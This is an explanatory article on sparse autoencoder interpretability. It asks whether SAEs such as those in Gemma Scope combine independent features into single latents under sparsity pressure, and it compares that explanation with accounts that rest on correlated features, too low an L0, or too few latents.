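# Do sparse autoencoders merge independent features to gain sparsity?

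## What Gemma Scope asked about sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. A language model receives text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. The individual numbers, or neurons, seldom stand for one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to Korean text, web requests, academic citations and English dialogue.

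Work on SAEs therefore starts instead from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each feature has its own direction in the space of activation vectors. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this thing is blue". Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the activation vector as a weighted sum of feature directions, with most of the weights at zero and the directions nearly at right angles to one another. There may be more features than the vector has entries, which researchers call superposition. Researchers use an SAE to try to recover the feature directions from a large number of unlabeled activation vectors.

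It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list *f(x)*, nearly all zeros, and each entry of the list is the activation of one latent, a learned unit of the SAE. The decoder then rebuilds *x*. Each latent has a decoder direction, and the reconstruction adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

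Here *W* and *b* are the numbers that training adjusts, and σ is a function that sets small or negative values to zero. Training lowers a loss. For Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, used

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which adds λ for every latent active on the token. The average number of active latents per token is the SAE's L0. The loss does not reward a latent for having one meaning or for matching something the model uses in its later layers. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's announcement of the release, presents that match as a hope, because finding the features the model really has may be the best way to rebuild activations from few parts.

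SAEs differ in how they enforce sparsity. Early ones, including those of Bricken and colleagues, used an L1 penalty, which penalizes the total size of the activations rather than the number that are nonzero. TopK SAEs have no penalty and keep only the K largest activations on each token. JumpReLU SAEs, the kind in Gemma Scope, set an activation to zero if it falls below a threshold learned separately for each latent.

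Many earlier papers used "feature" both for what the model represents and for what the SAE has learned. Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" for the learned direction. Every SAE has latents by construction, but researchers have to find out whether a given latent matches a feature of the model. The question about merging is about that match.

### The release and the open problem

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024, and the paper followed in August. The main release has more than 400 SAEs. They cover every layer and sublayer of the open Gemma 2 language models with about 2 and 9 billion parameters, and three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Each SAE comes in several versions with different sparsity, which brings the total above 2,000. Training them took over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Lieberum and colleagues released the weights largely because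 few outside groups could afford to train such a suite. Google has since released Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, 2026).

For Gemma Scope, released in 2024, Lieberum and colleagues trained a series of SAEs on one middle layer of the 2B model and another series on one middle layer of the 9B model. Within each series, the SAEs have matching sparsity coefficients and differ only in width, the total number of latents, which doubles at each step from about 16,000 to about 524,000. The team doubted that the widest SAE that can be trained is the best choice, even though wider SAEs reconstruct activations better at the same L0. They thought it plausible that the sparsity penalty leads wide SAEs to use latents for frequent combinations of features they already have, either in place of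 new features or alongside them. They add in section 4.2 that it is "currently unclear whether this is good or bad" for practical use. Their measurements don't establish whether it happens. Most latents fire more rarely as width grows, which could be because the wider SAEs represent combinations or because they find new, rare features.

The open problem is in Appendix A of the version published that November, in a list Neel Nanda wrote. Under the heading "Red-teaming SAEs", which means looking for ways they fail, item 5 reads: "Do SAEs learn spurious compositions of independent features to improve sparsity". Nanda adds that toy models had already shown the effect, citing a 2024 experiment, and asks "can we fix this?" Item 1 under the same heading is the broader question of whether SAEs find the "true" concepts in a model at all.

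The question combines a claim about what SAEs learn with a claim about why they learn it. The answer could be no even if merged latents were found throughout Gemma 2, because something other than the pressure for sparsity might have caused the merging, or the merged features might never have been independent.

### "Independent" and "spurious"

Lieberum and colleagues define neither word, and "independent" has at least three meanings that matter here.

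In statistics, two features are independent if the presence of one carries no information about the other. For example, if objects come in three colours and three shapes, with all combinations equally common, then a third are blue, a third are square, and a ninth (1/3 × 1/3) are blue squares. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) writes this condition as *p(a,b) = p(a)p(b)* and gives the latitude and longitude of place names as a possible example. It treats features that never occur together, such as different breeds of dog, as a separate case. Among the coloured shapes, blue is independent of square, but blue and red never occur together.

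A set of directions is linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The directions for "blue" and "square" would normally be linearly independent. A latent whose decoder direction is their sum is linearly dependent on them, and in that sense redundant. However, linear independence is a weak test of whether features are related. A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 linearly independent directions, so when a model uses superposition to store more features than it has dimensions, they cannot all be linearly independent, whatever they mean. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also shows that different features can have almost exactly the same direction.

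The third meaning is that the model uses the features separately. For example, it may use colour for one prediction and shape for another, with neither affecting how it handles the other. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) adopts a related idea from earlier work, causal separability. Two concepts are causally separable if the output is well defined for every combination of their values. Gender and language are an example, since a word can be male or female in English or in French. Steering the model along one such concept should leave the other unchanged. The decoder cannot guarantee separate use because it only adds directions together. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that later computation can make the effects of latents reinforce or suppress one another.

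Two features can be independent in one of these senses but not the other. "Starts with a capital" and "first word of a sentence" occur together far more often than they would by chance, yet a model might use them for different purposes. Colour and shape might be statistically independent in some body of text while the model has a special response to blue squares. In toy experiments, the experimenter picks the probabilities and so can fix the statistics exactly. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) also uses the stronger sense, describing the problem in terms of features that are "conceptually and functionally independent in the model".

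Calling a combined latent "spurious" means that the model has no such unit and that the SAE learned the combination only because it lowers the SAE's loss. If a model had a direction for the White House that it used to predict words about presidents, a "White House" latent would be correct, and an SAE with only "white" and "house" latents would be missing something. Showing that a latent is spurious therefore requires evidence that the model handles the parts separately, not just that the latent fires only on the combination. For Gemma 2, nobody has a list of the true features to check against.

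### Composition, splitting, absorption and hedging

Nanda's question is about a failure called composition. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with three colours and three shapes. A narrow SAE might have six latents, one per colour and one per shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A wider SAE could have nine latents, one per combination, so a blue square activates only one. The "blue square" latent is composed, while the "blue" and "square" latents are atomic. Composition makes activations sparser but requires a wider SAE, since *k* colours and *m* shapes need *k* + *m* atomic latents but *k* × *m* composed ones. The argument doesn't depend on colour and shape being correlated, so if composition happens for this reason, it can happen even when features are independent.

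Feature splitting occurs when a wider SAE replaces a broad latent with several specific ones. In an SAE with 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In an SAE with 4,096, they found three, which fired on letters, on digits, and on strings that encode ordinary text. These features are dependent, because a digit in base64 is always also base64. Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate latents for upper-case and lower-case L in a Gemma Scope SAE and remarked that a user may well prefer the pair to a single "starts with L" latent. Bricken and colleagues also noticed that latents could both split and merge as the SAE got wider, so the distinction between splitting and composition was unclear from the start.

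In feature absorption, the general latent remains but fails to fire on some inputs it should cover. Chanin and colleagues examined a Gemma Scope latent that seemed to detect words starting with S. It did not fire on "short", but a latent specific to that word did. The word-specific latent's decoder direction had absorbed a component of the "starts with S" direction, so one active latent represented both the word and its first letter. When the researchers removed that component, the word-specific latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

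Absorption requires a hierarchy, in which the specific feature never occurs without the general one. In a toy model with four features and an SAE with four latents, Chanin and colleagues found that the SAE recovered all four features perfectly when they fired independently. Absorption appeared when they made one feature fire only alongside another. This is only mild evidence against composition of independent features, because the SAE had as many latents as features and so had no extra latents for combinations.

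Hedging happens when an SAE has too few latents. If an SAE has a latent for "blue" but none for "square", and most squares in the data are blue, the "blue" latent can pick up a small component of "square" because that lowers the average reconstruction error. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed this with a one-latent SAE and two features. When the second feature fired only alongside the first, the latent's similarity to the second was about a quarter of its similarity to the first. When the second feature tended to appear without the first, the latent took on a negative component of it. When the two fired independently, the latent had no component of the second. So hedging requires the features to be correlated, positively or negatively, but it doesn't require a hierarchy. It comes from the reconstruction term of the loss and gets worse as the SAE gets narrower,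 whereas absorption comes from the sparsity penalty and gets worse as the SAE gets wider.

Of the four, only composition is supposed to affect unrelated features. Researchers measure absorption, splitting and composition separately, as in the benchmarks of *Tree SAE* (2026), but the symptoms overlap. Bussmann and colleagues treat high similarity between decoder directions as a sign of composition in Gemma 2 and as a sign of absorption in a toy model with a hierarchy. A "blue square" latent and an absorbing "short" latent both have a decoder direction that is the sum of two features. They differ in how those features occur in the data, and that information is not in the decoder.

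### Searching and steering with merged latents

Bricken and colleagues wanted interpretable units partly to monitor a model for a given feature and to change its behaviour in predictable ways. Merged latents interfere with both. The nine-latent SAE has no latent for "blue", only three that each cover some of the blue things, so a user who picks one of them misses the rest. An SAE with both a general "blue" latent and a "blue square" latent can be more misleading. If the general latent doesn't fire on blue squares, every example on which it does fire still looks right, so the user has no reason to suspect that it misses any. Chanin and colleagues raise the same worry about absorption in safety work, where someone monitoring for bias or deception needs a latent that catches every case.

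Steering means adding a direction to the activation vector while the model runs, to shift its output in a particular way. Someone who steers with the "blue square" latent to get more blue also gets more squares. An atomic latent would avoid this, but it would not guarantee good control. Wattenberg and Viégas describe ways in which the best vector for detecting a concept could differ from the best one for changing it. Users also sometimes want a composed latent, for instance to find blue squares, which is one reason it is reasonable for Gemma Scope to leave open whether compositions are good or bad.

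Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso support the practical concern by citing studies in which SAEs did worse than simpler methods at both detection and steering. They suspect that hedging is one of the core reasons. If they are right, correlation between features is a main cause of the poor performance, and the composition of independent features may account for much less of it.

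## The case that sparsity makes autoencoders merge independent features

Merging independent features can lower a sparse autoencoder's loss. In the example of coloured shapes, the six atomic latents and the nine composed ones both reconstruct every input exactly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty. The composed version uses one fewer active latent on every input, which lowers the loss by λ under Gemma Scope's L0 penalty.

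An L1 penalty depends on the total activation of the latents. Suppose the directions for colour and shape are at right angles and both features have size *A*. Two atomic latents, one for each feature, have a total activation of 2*A*. By Pythagoras's theorem, a single latent along the diagonal needs an activation of √2 *A*, or about 1.41*A*. This assumes that every decoder direction has length 1. Researchers often fix the length when they use an L1 penalty, because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder directions to compensate.

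*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the same incentive to merge features that occur together "even if they have no semantic relationship".

### Two features that can occur alone

Coloured shapes are a favourable example, because every input has both a colour and a shape. In text, most features are absent most of the time, and one often appears without the other. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use an invented word, "sidewalktree", to illustrate the difficulty. The word is efficient for someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk, but cannot be used to describe a tree on its own.

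An SAE with enough latents can avoid this problem by keeping a latent for each feature and adding one for the pair. Suppose two features have orthogonal unit directions *u* and *v*, and each is independently present with probability *p* and always has size 1. Three latents can then reconstruct every input. The first has encoder direction *u* − *v* and decoder direction *u*. The second has encoder direction *v* − *u* and decoder direction *v*. The pair latent uses (*u* + *v*)/√2 for both directions and stays off when its pre-activation is below 1.

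| Features present | Probability | Latent for *u* alone | Latent for *v* alone | Pair latent | Active latents in an atomic SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − *p*)² | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *u* only | *p*(1 − *p*) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *v* only | *p*(1 − *p*) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | *p*² | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 2 |

The atomic SAE has an average L0 of 2*p*, while the SAE with the pair latent has an average L0 of 2*p* − *p*² and makes no reconstruction error. Merging independent features therefore lowers the sparsity penalty by λ*p*² per token. The latent for *u* then does not fire when *v* is present, as in feature absorption.

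### How large the incentive is

The pair latent lowers the loss very little when the features are rare. With *p* = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the average loss falls by 0.00001. A latent for a feature that the SAE has missed can lower it much more. If the missing feature has size 1 and occurs on one token in a thousand, a latent for it replaces an error of 1 with a penalty of 0.1 each time the feature occurs. This lowers the average loss by 0.0009, which is ninety times the reduction from the pair latent. In this example, an SAE with one spare latent does better to use it on the missing feature if that feature occurs more than about once in 90,000 tokens.

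Common features can reverse the comparison. If *u* and *v* each occur on a tenth of tokens, the pair latent saves 0.001, slightly more than the latent for the rare feature. In general, for a missing feature of frequency *f*, the pair latent saves more when

$$\lambda p^2 > (1-\lambda)f$$

In a 2024 post that set off much of the debate, Demian Till imagined an SAE with three latents and three features to represent. Two of the features were common and tended to appear together in roughly fixed proportions, and the third was rare. He argued that the SAE might learn one latent for each common feature alone and one for the two together, leaving none for the rare feature. Making the SAE wider might not help, because it could use the extra latents for more combinations. Lowering the sparsity penalty would weaken the incentive to learn combinations, but also the pressure that is supposed to give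 each latent a single meaning.

The sparsity penalty only slightly favors merging independent features, but the effect is much stronger when features are correlated. If the two features occur together with probability *q*, the pair latent saves λ*q*. Suppose each still occurs on 1% of tokens, but *v* is present on half the tokens where *u* is. Then *q* is 0.005, compared with 0.0001 if they were independent, and the saving is fifty times as large.

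Variation in size weakens the incentive further. Suppose the two features are present with sizes *a* and *b*. A pair latent used alone can only add equal amounts of *u* and *v*, so the best it can do is to add (*a* + *b*)/2 of each. The remaining squared error is

$$\frac{(a-b)^2}{2}$$

If both sizes vary uniformly and independently between 0 and 1, this averages 1/12, or about 0.083. Replacing two active latents with one reduces the sparsity penalty by λ, so using the pair latent for every such input lowers the loss only if λ is greater than 1/12. It is also harder for the encoder to distinguish a lone feature from a pair. A lone *u* of size 1 activates the pair latent at 0.71, whereas a weak pair with sizes of 0.4 activates it at 0.57, so any threshold high enough to exclude the lone feature also excludes the weak pair.

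There are also far too many pairs of features to give each one a latent. Ten thousand features make about 50 million pairs, while the widest SAEs in Gemma Scope's width series have about 524,000 latents. An SAE should therefore combine independent features mainly when it has latents to spare, starting with the most frequent combinations. This fits Lieberum and colleagues' suspicion about wide SAEs, but it also means that many of the latents in wide SAEs should still go to new features if training works well.

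### The toy experiment and the dispute over it

The toy-model result that Nanda cited in the open problem comes from *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024), in which Anders, Neo and colleagues tested Till's argument on data whose features they had chosen. The data had two sets of two features, x₁ and x₂, and y₁ and y₂. Every input had one feature from each set, and the four possible pairs were equally common. A tiny network learned to compress these inputs into two hidden dimensions. It stored x₁ and x₂ in opposite directions along one axis, and y₁ and y₂ in opposite directions along the other.

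The researchers then trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on the two hidden numbers. They tried learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.003 and penalty coefficients from 0.01 to 1, with five SAEs at each setting. When the two features in an input always had the same size, most latents pointed away from the axes, towards pairs such as x₂ with y₁, but they came close to the exact diagonals that represent those pairs at only a few settings. In the run they describe in most detail, only one of the five SAEs recovered any of the original features. When the sizes were independent, the SAEs learned the pairs more cleanly and "almost uniformly". A few SAEs found the original features at high learning rates and low penalties, but others trained with the same settings learned pairs and reached a lower loss.

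Till had suggested adding a penalty on the cosine similarity between decoder directions, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Anders and colleagues tried two versions, and neither helped. The first used signed similarities, which gave the composed solution the same penalty as the correct one, because its four directions form the same cross turned by 45 degrees. The second used absolute values and sometimes made two latents collapse onto the same direction. To separate them, training would have had to rotate one past a position where its absolute similarities to the other three latents add up to 2.12, compared with 1 in the collapsed state.

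Commenters on the post objected that the SAEs had found the real structure of the data. An SAE receives only points in a plane, without the axes that the experimenters chose. When the two sizes are equal, every point lies on one of two diagonal lines, so the diagonals are the natural description and the x and y features are labels added by the experimenters. When the sizes are independent, the points fill a square, and the commenters said that the diagonals are the main directions of this dataset too.

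That explanation needs correcting for the filled square, whose variance is the same in every direction, but the L1 penalty still favours the diagonals. If the network stores all four features at equal length and the SAE reconstructs perfectly, latents along the axes have a total activation of *a* + *b*, which averages 1, and latents along the diagonals have a total of √2 times the larger of *a* and *b*, which averages 0.94. However, both versions have two active latents on almost every input, so an L0 penalty would not favour the diagonals. The result with independent sizes is therefore evidence about L1 penalties in particular, and does not show an SAE merging two features to reduce the number of active latents.

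Anders accepted the criticism that the equal-size dataset's true features were not the ones he had intended. He also said the criticism helped explain the result with independent sizes, and he came to doubt that this kind of dataset was the best way to study the problem.

The experiment with single features is harder to dismiss on these grounds. Here, 75% of inputs contained just one feature, so most points lay on the axes and the original features were visible in the data. More of the SAEs recovered them, but some still learned pairs, and neither the learning rate nor the penalty reliably predicted which would happen. With perfect reconstruction, however, the average total activation is now 0.625 for latents along the axes and 0.766 for latents along the diagonals, so the penalty is lower for the original features. The remaining failures may have come from training that got stuck in a poor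 solution, a problem Till had already suspected when he saw the equal-size results. The run shows that an SAE can miss features that often appear alone, but it is weak evidence that the sparsity penalty was the reason.

The size of the experiment also favoured composition. Two sets of two features have four features and four pairs, so an SAE needs no more latents for the pairs than for the features. Two sets of ten would have 20 features and 100 pairs, and Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the true features once the sets were large. Other toy models give mixed results. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes that sparse reconstruction can favour merging even when the true features are known, but Chanin and colleagues found that independent features stayed separate in their four-latent SAE. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase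 Diagram* (2026), SAEs did not merge features, as the paper defines merging, yet at most 3.6% of the true features in any run had a closely matching latent. An SAE's failure to find the true features is therefore not enough to show composition.

### Comparing SAEs of different widths

In real language models the true features are unknown, so researchers have compared SAEs with one another. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask, 2024) introduced a method that moves latents from a wide SAE into a narrower one and measures the effect on reconstruction. If adding a latent reduces the error, it carries information that the narrow SAE lacked, and the paper calls it a novel latent. If adding a latent increases the error, it duplicates information that the narrow SAE already represents, so it has to replace its counterparts there. The paper calls this a reconstruction latent.

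Leask and colleagues applied stitching to eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and to two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 and 33,000. Testing every combination of latents would have taken too much computation, so they classified the latents by cosine similarity. A latent in the wider SAE counted as novel if its similarity to every latent in the narrower one was below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma 2. For both models, they could turn the narrower SAE into the wider one step by step, by adding novel latents and then swapping groups of similar ones.

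Novel latents and reconstruction latents were both common. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest GPT-2 SAE, 657 were novel compared with the SAE of width 768. One of these fired on "make sure", which had no close match in the narrower SAE. Swapping in reconstruction latents almost always lowered the number of active latents, as the sparsity argument predicts. Some reconstruction latents were similar to several latents in the narrower SAE. Leask and colleagues took this as a sign of composition, since ordinary feature splitting would give each latent a single parent.

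The 0.7 threshold makes it hard to tell how common composition was. The sum of two equal perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of 0.707 to each, so a latent composed of two such directions would barely count as a reconstruction latent. A latent composed of three would have a similarity of 0.577 to each and would count as novel. The 657 novel latents could therefore include some compositions.

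### The meta-SAE and "Einstein"

To look for parts directly, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. They used the 49,152 decoder directions of a wide GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four on average to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system split into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

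The researchers checked whether these decompositions made sense by giving GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and asking it to pick that latent's description from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's decoder direction with the nearest one from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

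These results are good evidence that the latents of a wide SAE share components that people can interpret. But the meta-SAE explained only 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. Some of the rest might be specific to Einstein rather than shared with other scientists or other Germans. The meta-SAE also has a sparsity constraint, so its meta-latents might be compositions too. *MetaSAEs* (2026) uses the same kind of decomposition in a training penalty that discourages an SAE from learning directions that split easily.

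Leask and colleagues attribute the composed latents to the sparsity penalty, but they gave all their GPT-2 SAEs the same penalty coefficient and varied the width. Their comparison can therefore show that latents change as an SAE gets wider, but not how much of that change would disappear with a weaker penalty.

A direction that splits into parts does not show that the parts are independent. A mention of Einstein is nearly always a mention of a famous scientist, and the name always starts with E. If the model represents all of these properties whenever the name appears, a single latent that includes them replaces several active latents each time. The total saving is proportional to how often the name appears and does not depend on separate features coinciding by chance. "German" and "starts with E" may be almost independent across ordinary text and still occur together whenever the word is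 "Einstein". A meta-SAE trained only on decoder directions has no information about how often the parts occur together, so the split alone cannot show whether the SAE merged independent features or learned a latent for properties that occur together.

The model may also use the combination as a whole, as in the White House example. Predicting the next word after "Einstein" requires distinguishing him from other German-born scientists, and a direction specific to him could help. Splitting his decoder direction into parts does not test whether the direction affects the model beyond the combined effects of those parts.

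Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that the network itself may bind features together, although Leask and colleagues cite them among those who predicted composition from the sparsity penalty. A plain sum of feature directions cannot record which feature belongs to which object. A network might therefore represent a pair of features by multiplying their vectors and compressing the result, which would turn *m* features into as many as *m*² directions for combinations. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that Bricken and colleagues found latents for prepositions in scientific text and in discussions of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general. If the network does bind features this way, such latents describe it correctly.

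This kind of binding would not usually give the pair a direction equal to the sum of its parts. The meta-SAE split many latents into shared directions, which is therefore some evidence that much of their structure comes from ordinary addition. If the sparsity argument is right, composed latents should have this additive structure, but it would also appear if the model represented Einstein by activating "scientist" and "German" together.

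Leask and colleagues also tested whether wider SAEs become less useful, which could happen if composition breaks up general latents. They tried to predict known properties of text, such as its language or the sentiment of a review, from a single latent. Across eight datasets, accuracy did not fall steadily with width. In a separate test, they removed the latents most relevant to one concept and checked whether the model kept its information about other concepts. Wider SAEs tended to do worse, though not with every increase in width. Composition could explain this, but so could feature splitting or absorption, since both also spread a concept over more latents.

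## The case that correlated features and wrong settings cause the merging

Latents can also mix features because the SAE has the wrong settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that the correct L0 is the number of features active on an average input. An SAE with a lower L0 mixes features that tend to occur together or that rarely do. Peng and colleagues argue that wider SAEs learn more of a model's individual features, starting with the most common, provided enough latents can be active at once. On this view, the right amount of sparsity does no harm, and latents mix features because the features are correlated or because the SAE has too few latents or too few active ones.

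### When the L0 is too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used toy data with a known true L0. The smallest version has five features at right angles to one another, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature, f₀, is correlated with the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. They trained BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so their L0 can be a fraction.

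At an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five features. At an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each took on a component of f₀, positive when the correlation was 0.4 and negative when it was −0.4. At zero correlation, the latents did not mix features. The main runs at 1.8 started from the correct solution, so training moved the SAE away from it.

A larger version has 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with that L0 recovered every feature. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but at 5, every latent was mixed. Raising the L0 from 2 to 11 during training left many latents wrong, but lowering it from 20 did not.

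If L0 is too low for an SAE to activate a latent for every feature present, the SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing some of the missing features into the active latents. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true feature directions. Researchers who choose SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0 would therefore reject the correct one.

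Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a version of this for a simplified SAE. Suppose features *i* and *j* are both present, with sizes *mᵢ* and *mⱼ*, but only latent *i* is active. If this happens with probability *P*, tilting latent *i* towards feature *j* by a small amount ε changes the expected error at the rate

$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2P\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j]$$

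where the average is over the inputs on which it happens. The sizes are positive, so the tilt always reduces the error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that features only have to occur together for this pressure to exist, and need not be correlated. That conflicts with their own experiment, which found no mixing at zero correlation and negative mixing at negative correlation.

The decoder's bias, a constant added to every reconstruction, probably accounts for the difference, because the proof leaves it out. A bias can supply the average amount of the missing feature. Latent *i* can then improve on that average only if its activation is correlated with the amount of the feature present.

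However, the result at zero correlation does not rule out composition, because the SAE had only five latents for five features. A latent for a pair would have had to replace a latent for a single feature. If the features were independent, had size 1 whenever they were active, and shared an SAE with seven latents, one extra latent could represent f₁ and f₂ together and the other could represent f₃ and f₄ together. Each pair occurs on 16% of inputs, so the L0 would fall from 2 to 1.68 with no reconstruction error. An SAE limited to an L0 of 1.8 could reconstruct every input by composing independent features.

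### The L0 of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B

The true L0 of a real model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of it in the decoder. Latents that contain parts of the same features have overlapping decoder directions, so the researchers averaged the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of directions. In the toy data, this average was lowest at the true L0.

They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B at many values of L0. The similarity rose sharply once the L0 fell below about 200. Scores on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a few latents can predict a labelled property of a text, were best at about the same L0. They found a similar match in Llama 3.2 1B. Most public SAEs they looked up have an L0 below 100, which would make them too sparse.

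The match is looser than in the toy data. For layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the similarity is nearly flat above an L0 of 200 and reaches its minimum somewhere in that flat part, so the estimate of 200 comes from the bend in the curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. There may also be no single right L0 for all latents, since at an L0 of 750 on layer 12, some latents seemed to have become cleaner while others had become more mixed.

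An SAE that composes independent features could produce the same curve. The latents "blue square" and "blue circle" share the direction for "blue", which gives them a cosine similarity of 0.5 if the three feature directions are perpendicular and equally weighted. A lower L0 also favors such latents. The Gemma result is good evidence that a low L0 makes latents overlap and less useful, but it does not show that the features were correlated.

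### When there are too few latents

Feature hedging has a similar cause. Because the error is squared, partly reconstructing two features can produce less error than reconstructing one exactly and missing the other. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues consider an SAE with a single latent. The first feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with a second feature on 10%. If both features have size 1 and there is no bias, a latent that points exactly at the first feature has an expected error of 0.1. Tilting it about 17 degrees towards the second lowers the error to about 0.07.

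A sparsity penalty can prevent this tilt if the second feature sometimes occurs without the first, because a tilted latent then fires on more inputs, which raises the penalty. Chanin and colleagues found that a strong enough L1 penalty removed the mixing between positively correlated features in this case. It made no difference when the second feature never occurred alone, or when the correlation was negative.

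When the features were independent, the bias absorbed the second one instead, with a size of 0.2, equal to that feature's frequency. This supports the earlier explanation of why a low L0 did not mix uncorrelated features. With two latents, the SAE recovered both features even when they were correlated. Again, it had no spare latent to represent the pair.

To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 12, added 64 latents to each, and trained them further. They compared the old latents with those of a copy that had the same further training but no new latents. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, its decoder direction should have changed along the new latent's direction. For example, when a new latent for CSS stylesheets appeared, the old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an HTML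 attribute used to link stylesheets.

The movement was much smaller in wider SAEs, but it was still greater than chance at 65,536 latents. Width mattered more than L0. These results fit the claim that small SAEs mix features, although the measure does not distinguish correlated features from independent ones. It would also count a "blue square" latent as hedging if that latent lost part of "square" after a "square" latent appeared.

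### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues assume a stronger form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which a model builds every representation from a fixed list of *M* atomic features, using at most *K* at a time. They then ask whether a different set of directions could describe the same representations equally well.

Their uniqueness theorem shows that, under certain conditions, no other set of directions can reconstruct every representation exactly with fewer than *K* active. A set with fewer than *M* directions needs at least 2*K* active on some input. Only the original set has the same *M* and *K*.

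One condition, called richness, is that every combination of *K* features occurs and that their sizes vary freely. Formally, the sizes seen for a combination must not all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. Features of equal size break this condition. If *u* and *v* always have size 1, every input with both has sizes (1, 1), which lie on the line where the two are equal. The coloured shapes also break the condition, partly because blue and red never occur together, and there the composed latents do better than the theorem would allow.

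A little variation in size can restore richness, but the theorem is about exact reconstruction. If *u* has size 1 and *v* has size 0.9, a single latent for the pair leaves a squared error of only 0.005. With λ = 0.1, replacing two active latents with one reduces the sparsity penalty by 0.1, which is twenty times that error. An SAE trained on Gemma Scope's loss could therefore learn the pair latent even though an exact description requires the separate features.

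Adding composed latents also creates more than one way to describe an input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a theorem by Donoho and Elad (2003) that guarantees a unique sparse description only when few enough directions are active. The limit is stricter when the directions overlap more. An SAE with latents for "blue", "square" and "blue square" can describe a blue square with the first two latents or with the third alone, and a sparsity penalty favours the third.

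### The recovery principle

The recovery principle, the second main theorem of Peng and colleagues, covers SAEs with fewer latents than there are features. It allows errors in the reconstruction, but the total error has to be within a constant factor of the best possible. An SAE with *m* latents then approximately recovers every feature whose frequency *pᵢ* satisfies

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where *T(m)* is the combined frequency of all the features after the *m* most common ones, and *C* is a constant. Wider SAEs leave out less, so *T(m)* falls and the list of recovered features grows.

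The theorem allows correlation, but each feature must sometimes occur without each of the others, and the sizes must vary. Another theorem covers hierarchies.

In the "sidewalktree" example, someone with a vocabulary of only two words could choose "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk" and describe a lone tree by combining them. That description would take only one word if the vocabulary were "tree" and "sidewalk" instead. The argument depends on the small vocabulary, because a three-word vocabulary could include "tree", "sidewalk" and "sidewalktree".

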